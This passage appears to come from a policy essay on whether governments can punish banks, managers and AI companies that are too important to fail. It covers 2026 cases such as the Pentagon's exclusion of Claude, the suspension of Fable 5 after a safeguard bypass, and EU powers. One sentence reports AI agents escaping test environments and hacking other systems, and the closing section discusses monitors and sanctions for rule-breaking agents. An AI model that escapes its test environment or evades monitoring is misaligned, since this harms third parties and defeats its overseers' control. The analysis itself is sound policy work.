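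Someone must also be willing to take the money from the managers. Directors may not want to punish colleagues whose strategy they approved, or to admit in public that the profits were false. New owners or the state have fewer such ties. The Swiss finance ministry cancelled or cut bonuses at Credit Suisse, but the country's highest court did not confirm until October 2026 that the ministry could do so.

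### The Swiss proposals of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government proposed writing both ideas into law. Banks with at least 250 employees would have to set out which senior managers are responsible for what. *Schweiz vill undvika ett nytt bankfiasko* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the rules for systemically important banks would provide for deferring bonuses and reclaiming them after misconduct. FINMA could also intervene earlier and fine a bank up to 10 percent of its annual operating income.

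The proposals respond to the failure at Credit Suisse, where FINMA had acted against the bank far more often than against individuals. The measures aimed at managers may be more useful than the fines. A bank with operating income of 40 billion francs could face a fine of 4 billion, but FINMA would hesitate to impose that on a weak bank during a run. FINMA could still ban the responsible executive, and a clear record of who was in charge would make the case easier to prove.

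Public consultation ended on 19 November, and the rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest.

### Scapegoats

A company that wants to protect its leaders can offer prosecutors a junior employee instead. The executives who negotiate with the government may also control the internal investigation, and Garrett warns that they can stay out of trouble while lower-level employees take the blame. Yates's condition does not prevent this if the company decides which facts are relevant. Responsibility maps help because they show which senior managers are responsible. But firms draw the maps themselves and can assign a risky job to someone with little power over it. Some respondents to the British consultation also feared that having fewer senior roles would put too much responsibility on the people who remained in them.

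Garrett also sees a danger in charging only individuals. The company can keep the practices that led to the crime, and victims may go unpaid because no employee could afford to compensate them. In some cases many people each made a small mistake and nobody deserves prison. Personal penalties therefore work best alongside whatever penalty the company can credibly face, such as a limit on its growth.

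### Insurance and indemnity

A fine on a manager loses its force if the company or an insurer pays it. British rules forbid firms from paying fines that the FCA imposes on their staff, or insuring against them, but a firm can partly get around these rules by raising salaries in advance. Nobody else can serve a manager's prison sentence or ban, which is one reason Werle emphasizes non-monetary penalties so heavily.

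Companies can still pay their managers' legal fees, and prosecutors cannot easily stop them. In the KPMG tax-shelter case, a judge dismissed the charges against 13 defendants in 2007 because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying the defendants' legal fees. Well-funded defences may help explain why about 15 percent of the prosecutions in Garrett's data failed, a rate he says is far higher than usual for federal white-collar cases.

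### Deterred talent

Honest people may refuse senior jobs if they could be punished for other people's crimes. Suppose a careful manager has a 1 percent chance each year of a wrongful £2 million penalty. A firm could offset that risk with £20,000 a year of extra pay, perhaps more for a cautious person. It would have more trouble compensating her for a risk of prison, so the case for requiring proof of personal guilt is strongest when the penalty is prison.

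There is little sign that managers have left in large numbers in Britain, though nobody counts the people who never apply. According to the government's summary of the consultation, firms mainly complained about paperwork and slow approvals. But there have been so few penalties that managers have had little to fear. Penalties frequent enough to deter misconduct might also scare off more managers who have done nothing wrong.

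### Indispensable managers

The enforcer's rule applies to people as well as companies. For a manager, H is usually small because someone else can do the job. H can be large when lenders trust a bank only because of its chief executive, or when a founder controls the votes and holds the key relationships. Companies can face a similar choice. The chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November 2026, less than two weeks after he resigned, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

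Managers can make themselves harder to replace by keeping rivals weak and withholding information, much as firms gain protection by becoming entangled with others. A regulator can counter this while the firm is healthy by requiring a named successor for each senior role and having deputies run the business for a few weeks each year. If the deputies cope, officials will know that they can remove the manager without seriously harming the firm.

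## Whether governments would rescue AI companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. It had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly on computing power, while its sales were running at about $20 billion a year. These figures come from a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. A company like this can fail without breaking any law, and a government would then have to decide whether to rescue it.

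### OpenAI and the "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance AI chips. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, so a guarantee that cut their interest rate by one percentage point would save them about $1 billion a year.

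Altman had recently made a similar-sounding remark to the economist Tyler Cowen, that the government would end up as AI's insurer of last resort. The day after Friar's interview, he explained that he had meant catastrophes such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, not a company's debts. He wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and added, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised no federal bailout. He said the country had at least five leading AI developers, so others could replace one that failed. Officials also said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

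Altman's denial covered less than it seemed to. Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. It had also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of the electrical equipment that data centres need. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay on AI policy, Leicht defends such requests as sensible industrial policy that critics mistook for a bailout. He has a point, since every qualifying company would get the credit, whether or not it was in trouble. But Kornai lists tax relief and easy credit among the ways to soften a budget, and a company with large commitments would gain the most from both.

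Senator Elizabeth Warren's January letter asked OpenAI to explain by 13 February what help it had sought and how it planned to pay its bills. She calculated that even if the company took in $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, it would fall $300 billion short of its commitments. The estimate leaves out the $90 billion OpenAI expected to earn in 2026 and 2027, and any growth after 2030. It also leaves out salaries and every other cost, so the real gap could be larger. The White House had never answered her earlier letter about a possible bailout, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

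Leicht thinks OpenAI wanted people to expect a rescue more than it wanted the rescue itself. Investors who expect one will lend more readily, and politicians who fear a crash will hesitate to withdraw their support. On this view, Friar's remark hurt the company because it forced officials to rule out a rescue, a possibility they had left vague.

### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

A year later the White House did intervene at an AI company, but it provided no money. AI shares were already weak. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026, The Next Web reported.

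Nvidia's chairman said on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. On Sunday 22 November, President Trump phoned in to a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, according to *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026). Trump's allies had told him that Huang himself was "too big to fail". The board reinstated Huang the next morning, and Nvidia's shares were up roughly 34 percent by midday, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

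Nvidia did not mention share prices in its own statement. It said the directors had voted unanimously after several meetings with Huang satisfied them about his candour and ability to lead. They relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government" in concluding that he posed no security risk. Independent directors would finish their investigation of the suspected intelligence operation, and the company would hire a chief compliance officer. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, questioned the security finding, asking "Based on what?", according to Reklaitis (2026), in *Trump’s push to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

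Trump was more open about the market's influence on him. In a CNBC interview reproduced in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), he said the sell-off had "probably" influenced him, but that he cared more about the chips Huang had yet to design. On 1 December he claimed to have "stopped a market collapse" (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"*).

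Critics called this the first government bailout of the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *The NVIDIA Bailout*, also compared it to the emergency rescues of the financial crisis. The word "bailout" fits loosely at best, because the government spent nothing, Nvidia was not failing, and its own board had accepted Huang's departure. The episode looks more like the government protecting an indispensable manager, with the share price serving as the estimate of collateral harm.

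The estimate was poor, because the jump on 23 November shows that investors wanted Huang back, but not that the market would have collapsed without him. His return did not end the slump. By 2 December Nvidia's shares had fallen 5 percent in a week, and an index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Trump also had other possible motives. According to *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026), Huang was a trusted adviser who had given money towards the president's new ballroom, and Trump's Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside institutions manage his portfolio and that he has no say in it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the decision came from fear of a crash and how much from loyalty. Another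 president facing the same falling prices might have left the matter to the board.

No known penalty was at stake in the decision. Several investigations of Huang and Nvidia remain open, and on 3 December a Justice Department official told senators that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by either, Newsweek reported. But Trump has already declared Huang more or less exonerated, and Curi and colleagues report that Huang's opponents inside the administration now risk a backlash from the president. An official who later wants to punish Nvidia, perhaps over smuggled chips, will know that the president treats the company's share price as a national concern.

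### A government that owns shares

On 24 November Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about asking for a government stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late", according to *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A week later, senior officials told the news site Semafor to take the idea seriously, though nobody had yet proposed it to Nvidia. The government had already taken 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and it now owns parts of 41 private businesses, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

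Ownership gives the government another reason not to punish a company. If the government held 10 percent of a company worth $4 trillion, a penalty that cut the share price by 5 percent would reduce the value of its stake by $20 billion. It already has a smaller interest of this kind in Nvidia, which agreed to hand over 15 percent of its revenue from sales of older chips to China. The officials who decide which chips Nvidia may sell there work for a government that earns money from those sales.

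The argument for governments taking a stake in AI companies is that taxpayers may end up supporting these companies anyway and should share in the profits. The US government got most of AIG in return for its loan, but only because AIG was about to fail. A healthy company would presumably give up much less, and its lenders might treat the government's stake as a promise of rescue.

### What an AI company's failure would damage

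The damage would begin with lenders. Technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits but increasingly borrow to build them, and smaller builders borrow against their chips. Banks, insurers, pension funds and private credit funds supply the money, often through companies set up to own a single project, which makes it hard to see who would bear a loss. Senator Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, describes this debt as opaque. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that about half of the expected spending on AI infrastructure would need outside financing, mostly debt, and that losses on this lending could threaten financial stability if share prices fell.

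Suppose a data centre's chips cost 100 and a lender put up 70. If OpenAI failed and demand dropped, the chips might sell for 50. The owner would lose its 30 and the lender would lose 20. Other lenders hold the same kind of chips as security, so each forced sale would reduce the value of their security. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser who now works for the investment firm PGIM, described this chain of losses to Axios. He also thought perhaps half of the investment then lifting American growth could stop.

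The companies are also tied to one another. Warren's letter describes a 2025 deal in which Nvidia promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's systems. OpenAI had also committed to spending $300 billion with the cloud company Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, which owned about 27 percent of OpenAI. If OpenAI failed, these suppliers could lose a huge customer and, in some cases, a large investment. Sacks's argument that other developers would take OpenAI's place holds if OpenAI fails through its own mistakes, but it is much weaker if all the developers run short of money at once.

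Falling share prices would hurt people who never lent to an AI company. If households spend 3 cents less a year for every dollar of share wealth they lose, a $10 trillion fall would cut annual spending by $300 billion, about 1 percent of American output. The $500 billion that Schiff says the sector lost in the first six days of the Nvidia scandal would cut spending by only $15 billion. The richest tenth of families own about 85 percent of the shares, so most of the loss would fall on people who can bear it, but their spending supports other people's jobs.

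Officials might also rescue a developer for its strategic value, as the US government did with the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. Leicht doubts that this argument would persuade people after a crash, because they would ask why such an important technology had not earned enough to cover its costs. That seems hasty, because a technology can be valuable to the armed forces even if the investors who paid too much to build it go bankrupt. The stronger objection to a rescue is that the government needs the models and the engineers, not the existing shareholders.

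### Why officials might let one fail

The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, has argued that AI companies are not banks, and the difference matters a great deal for how much a failure would harm others. ChatGPT's users have no deposits to withdraw in a run or lose access to if OpenAI closes. OpenAI depends on raising new money almost constantly, so investors could bring it down by refusing to supply more. But that would probably take months, giving officials and customers much longer to prepare than a bank run does.

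Data centres can also outlast the companies that paid for them. In the example, a buyer who gets the chips for 50 needs to earn a return on only half of the original cost, and can therefore rent them out for less and still make a profit. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, networks kept carrying calls and data while their owners went through bankruptcy. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI, because chips become obsolete much faster than buried cables. Leicht adds that much of the promised spending is on data centres that nobody has built yet, and cancelling those would mostly affect plans rather than existing property.

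If OpenAI went bankrupt, a business that uses its models could switch to a rival such as Anthropic or Google, provided the rival had enough spare computing power and the switch didn't break the business's own software. OpenAI could also keep its service running while a court sold it, since customers' payments would cover at least part of the running costs.

The politics are harder to predict. Leicht notes that AI developers employ few people, unlike the carmakers the government rescued in 2008 and 2009, and that AI is unpopular, so a bailout could lose a president votes. A stock market crash could too, and the Nvidia episode suggests that Trump, at least, worries more about a crash.

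The government could probably let a single AI developer fail, even a very large one. A slump that hit several developers, their suppliers and their lenders at once would be much harder to ignore. Even then, officials could cut interest rates or lend to sound banks without saving any AI company. Such help would mostly protect lenders, and lenders who expect it have less reason to be careful about financing data centres now.

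### What a promise of no bailout is worth

Schiff wants Congress to tell the industry that "no company is too big to fail" and that taxpayers will not rescue it. That would be easy to say and would bind nobody. Henry Paulson refused to bail out Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, but reversed himself eight weeks later. Singh predicted that the government would not step in for OpenAI, and he may be right about one company. But the damage he describes might change officials' minds in a wider crisis.

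A law would be stronger than a statement, but it would have to cover many kinds of help. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been allowed to make emergency loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, not to one failing company, but in 2020 it used such programmes to buy the bonds of hundreds of large companies. The government could also help an AI developer by signing a generous defence contract, buying its shares or extending a tax credit. A ban that covered all of this would also block a lot of ordinary government business, and Congress could still repeal it.

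The promise would be easier to believe if a failure did less harm. Schiff also asks regulators to reduce risk and debt before a crisis, which could do more than the promise. If lenders could lend only 40 against chips worth 100, they would lose nothing if the chips' value fell to 50, and the owners would bear the whole loss. Regulators can impose such limits directly on banks and insurers. Private credit funds are harder to regulate, but regulators could limit how much banks lend to them and require the funds to disclose which data centres they have financed.

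Congress could also set the terms of a rescue in advance instead of promising that there will never be one. A law could require that when an AI company receives emergency help, its shareholders lose their stakes, its top managers lose their jobs, and its lenders take a share of the losses. As in a bank resolution, officials could enforce the first two conditions without interrupting the company's service. They would be more tempted to spare the lenders, especially if those were banks or pension funds.

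## What happened when governments withdrew AI models

In 2026 the US government twice forced AI models out of use after people had started to rely on them. In February it banned its agencies and armed forces from using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models. Whether or not Anthropic deserved them, both orders provide evidence of how much disruption losing a model causes, which people debating whether to rescue AI companies mostly have to guess.

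### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

The Defense Department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The department came to rely on that one model. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, has since called this reliance a mistake unrelated to the later dispute, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

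The dispute was over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use AI tools for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that no military contractor or supplier could do any business with the company (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Days later he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Like debarment, this label lets the government exclude a company from contracts, on the grounds that its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage.

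The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's products in the war with Iran, which began the day after it banned them. Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Next Web reported that Maven ran Claude at the time. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

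It could do this because the ban allowed six months for removal, and Anthropic had to keep supplying Claude in the meantime. In terms of the enforcer's rule, the delay lowered H. Suppose that excluding a supplier brings benefits (D + R) of 5. Nobody will believe a threat to remove its software overnight if that would do harm of 12, but the threat becomes believable if removal over six months would do harm of only 3. H stays at 3 only if the supplier cooperates, because one that stopped supplying its software on the day of the ban could push H back towards 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company would support a smooth transition.

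The delay was also awkward because the Pentagon was demanding continued access to Claude while forbidding other contractors to use it, as Anthropic's lawyers pointed out (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Officials could answer that removing Claude suddenly in wartime was the greater danger, but they would then be admitting how much they depended on it.

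### How long the removal took

On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military units and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, starting with critical systems such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Units could ask for an exemption only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). CBS News reported that only Davies could grant one.

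Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but Davies's March memo moved it to 2 September and a nearly identical memo in April moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Some of the time went on paperwork, as the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. On 9 July its research laboratory formally told contractors to list every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September.

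Many contractors found the list hard to compile. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought from one company sends requests to Claude through another. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that contractors might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. He expected a flurry of waiver requests.

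Some small firms moved much faster. Within about a week of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for military work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Start-ups usually know what their software contains, and those that depend on defence contracts have a strong reason to act quickly.

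On 10 September, two weeks after Hegseth's original deadline, Michael said that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved to other models. He said Maven had moved "months ago" and that he expected to finish the rest by the end of the month. Maven was therefore among the quicker systems to change even though it was being used in a war, probably because officials had put critical systems first and Palantir could replace the model in one place. The remaining 10 percent may include the systems that are hardest to change.

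The replacements came from Anthropic's rivals. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, much faster than either. He had an obvious interest in saying so while the department was in court with Anthropic. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the department's unclassified AI platform, which cannot run agents or work inside an email inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence that the new models are worse.

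Nobody has published a measure of how the change affected military work, so H is still uncertain. But the Pentagon excluded a supplier it had relied on heavily, during a war, and found substitutes in about six months. It could not have done the same with Boeing. The main difference is that several companies make models of similar quality, and at least two of them were willing to supply the Pentagon on terms it accepted. If every leading developer had insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had no alternative supplier, however easy the software was to replace.

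Michael says the department now wants several models at once, because the leading one changes every month or even every week. This would give it the second supplier that Stevenson and Wagoner recommend, and should make it easier to exclude a company next time. Keeping a second AI model ready also costs far less than keeping a second aircraft factory.

### What the courts allowed

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

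| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures in dispute | A designation under a military procurement law, the ban on contractors' business with Anthropic, and bans at several other agencies | Exclusion from military systems and defence work under a 2018 supply chain law |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | Retaliation for protected speech, without enough notice | Enough evidence of a risk that the law covers |
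| What the Pentagon may do | Stop using Claude and choose another supplier | Remove Claude and keep it out of defence work |

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". She found that the procurement law concerns threats such as sabotage, not a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. She also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which she called a "secondary boycott". Officials had already narrowed that ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense.

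The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend the other exclusion while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They found that it had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's political views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

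The courts described Claude differently. Lin found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically after delivery nor see how the Pentagon used the model. Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Both may be right, since a model can have general safeguards that are separate from two clauses in a contract. But if Katsas is right, a government that relies on an AI model risks having the developer's built-in restrictions block a task, a risk it does not face with BP's fuel.

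Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but contractors can use it for other customers. Neither court based its decision on collateral harm, but the exclusion that survived causes less of it than the wider blacklist would have. The exclusion mostly inconveniences the Pentagon and its contractors, whereas much of the harm from the blacklist would have fallen on companies whose business with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military.

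On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. A victory may come too late to restore the business, because the Pentagon has rebuilt its systems around other models and even Lin's ruling does not require it to use Anthropic's again. Anthropic had told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

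### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model yet. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected cyber-defenders and companies that run infrastructure, through a joint programme with the government.

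Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The law professor Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that the company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline he cites, it had 90 minutes to do so.

The government said it acted because somebody had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that nobody had shown any harm, and that other public models had similar abilities. It then trained a new filter to block the method. Officials had loosened the restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

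The order did more collateral harm than its wording suggests. If 40 percent of a model's users are foreign nationals, an official who reads the order literally will expect 40 percent of users to lose access, but all of them do because the company cannot tell which users are foreign nationals. A penalty can be narrower if the developer can separate its users by country or type of customer, and a regulator could require that ability in advance.

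Most of the public probably lost little. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have built anything on it that would not work with the model they had used the week before. The cyber-defenders had more at stake. About fifty organisations had been using an earlier version of Mythos since April to find flaws in their software, but the order covered only the two new models, so they could presumably fall back on the earlier one. It makes sense that Mythos came back first, since its users were protecting systems that many other people rely on.

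Anthropic's point about comparable models affects both sides of the enforcer's rule. If users can get the same abilities elsewhere, withdrawing one model does them little harm, which lowers H. But it also does little to keep those abilities from attackers, which lowers D. The withdrawals that are easiest to carry out may therefore achieve the least, unless officials act against all the similar models at once.

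The episode is a weak test of dependence because the model was so new. The same order would be much harder to sustain for 19 days against a model that thousands of companies had used for a year. That summer, OpenAI also delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. Nobody can depend on an unreleased model, so the delay did little harm beyond OpenAI's lost sales. Kydland and Prescott's ban on building in the flood plain similarly works because it takes effect before there are houses to protect.

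Officials may not always have this option. Perez notes that the legal basis for the June order was never published, and that an executive order signed a week earlier expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval of new models before release. OpenAI's delay rested on voluntary agreements, and a company with more to lose or better lawyers might refuse.

### Chinese models that companies have downloaded

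Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it controls access to the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so a company that has downloaded a copy can run it on its own computers indefinitely. Neither the developer nor a government can switch that copy off remotely.

Many American companies now use such models from China because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called this a security risk and gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of companies that use the models. They warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

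That forecast comes from people who want restrictions now, which gives them some reason to make later removal sound difficult. Officials in the HSBC case argued for leniency because they feared the harm of punishing the bank, while the House chairs use a similar fear to argue for acting early. The Pentagon moved about 90 percent of its classified work in a little over six months, which suggests that "years" is too long for most individual companies. But the Pentagon could give orders to everyone involved. A government trying to remove Chinese models from the whole economy would first have to find out which companies use them, including those that bought software without knowing which model was inside.

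The substitutes could also cost more. The companies chose the Chinese models partly for their price, so a company that moves to a more expensive American one pays the difference every year, on top of the cost of moving. Moving also takes more work the longer a company waits. If it builds ten tools a year on a Chinese model and an engineer needs a month to convert each one, leaving takes ten months of work after one year and thirty months after three.

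The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Both ideas keep H low. The ban would apply where the government already has a say, and a good American model would give everyone else an alternative. A complete ban would be much less credible once most of the software industry had adopted Chinese models.

Unlike Claude's users, users of open-weight models have their own copies. These would keep working if relations with China broke down, although users might stop getting improved versions. They depend much less on the company that made the model than on having some model that suits their software.

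### The European Commission's unused power

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, 2026). The Commission has not yet used its power to restrict access.

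The fine is a credible threat because the company could afford it, but that also makes it a mild penalty. OpenAI's sales were running at roughly $20 billion a year in late 2025, which would put the maximum fine at $600 million. The company lost about that much every eight days in the first half of that year. Investors who cover such losses would probably cover the fine too, so it is unlikely to endanger the company.

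Restricting access would hurt a provider more, but it would also hurt European businesses that use the model, to a degree that depends on whether they can switch. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks, after AI agents from each company had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. European customers of one company could move to the other, but if the Commission restricted both at the same time, the remaining providers might not have enough computing power for everyone. Two companies that commit the same offence may therefore be safer from the heaviest penalty than one, much as banks gain protection by failing together.

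Some lawyers also argue that a research exemption means the law does not cover such testing. If they are right, the Commission would lack the power to act in these cases, and we could infer nothing about dependence from its restraint. If the law does apply, the Commission could restrict a single model and give customers several months to stop using it, as the Pentagon did.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

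These cases are unusual because somebody stopped the system. Perez analyzed 1,213 of some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them, which leaves about 240 where somebody did.

Two language models from different laboratories independently classified each incident, following instructions that Perez had fixed in advance. Fixing the instructions first makes it harder to adjust the categories until they produce a striking result. Using two models can catch errors that only one makes, but both can make the same error. For instance, if a news report appeared before a company took its system offline, both models could reasonably classify the system as not stopped.

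The excluded incidents probably matter less. The share with no stop would fall to about 69 percent if somebody had stopped the system in all of them, and rise to about 83 percent if nobody had. A larger problem is that a list of harmful incidents leaves out systems that somebody stopped before they did any harm, so the share for all dangerous systems could be well below 80 percent.

A system may go unstopped even when nobody depends on it. A fraudster who clones a voice for one phone call has finished before the police hear of it. In other cases no official had the authority to intervene, or the people who noticed the harm did not know whose system it was. Where a stop had been possible, Perez asked whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing. An official who had both, but held back because too many people relied on the system, does not fit neatly into either group. So although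 the 80 percent figure is good evidence that stops are rare, we can infer very little from it about how many systems are too important to stop.

In Perez's breakdown, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional. Legislators could supply much of that but have hardly begun. He surveyed forty AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven.

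For physical harms and for agents, which are AI systems that act on their own through other software, the gap was mostly technical. New legal powers would not be enough in these cases because nobody had a reliable way to use them. An agent may run in several places under several companies' control, so stopping it in one place can leave it running in another. Perez also wants fallbacks that work without AI, so that switching a system off would do less harm.

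## Whether an AI system itself could be beyond punishment

A company that relies on an AI model may keep using it after it has done serious harm, because switching it off would do even more harm. The model would then have the same protection as a giant bank, even if its developer could easily afford a fine.

### What punishing an AI system could mean

| Penalty | Effect on the service | Nearest equivalent for a bank |
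|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model | Stops | Losing its licence |
| Removing some of its permissions | Continues with fewer functions | A ban on one line of business |
| Retraining it | Continues, perhaps after a break | None |
| Fining its developer or operator | Continues unchanged | A fine |

A developer can take many steps between doing nothing and fully withdrawing a system. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists measures such as blocking certain users, limiting the number of requests, filtering the output and barring high-stakes uses. Milder steps are common in practice. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, found some fines and bans on use, but also cases where companies removed a harmful feature and kept the rest of the system.

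None of this is likely to punish the system in the way prison punishes a person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents do not by default care about money or freedom, so fines and confinement take away nothing they value. Building an agent that cares about its own money could set its interests against those of the people it works for. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) reports that some legal scholars treat deletion as the counterpart of capital punishment. It also reports that two of them, Abbott and Sarch, think punishing an AI might deter people from developing similar products, but that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

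In the enforcer's rule, most of the gain from withdrawing a model is therefore the direct benefit, D, of removing a harmful system. The reputational benefit, R, comes mainly from other developers and operators, who may take more care. A fine can also make a developer fix its model, but the government may have to rescue a developer that the fine would ruin. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that governments cannot credibly refuse to rescue a critical industry, which the most advanced AI may become.

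### Schemes that rely on penalties

Some proposals for making AI agents follow rules depend on penalties. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes public rules for agents, a log of their actions, and a controller that imposes sanctions on agents that break the rules. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) says that for this to work, an agent must lose more from the sanction than it could gain by breaking the rules. Obeying is then the agent's best choice, whatever its values. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests sanctions that escalate from a lower score to fewer capabilities and finally to exclusion from the network.

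The condition also has to allow for the chance that nobody imposes the sanction. An agent that weighs costs against gains will obey only if

c × p × S > g

where c is the chance that monitors catch it, p is the chance that someone then imposes the sanction, S is what the sanction costs the agent, and g is what it gains by breaking the rule.

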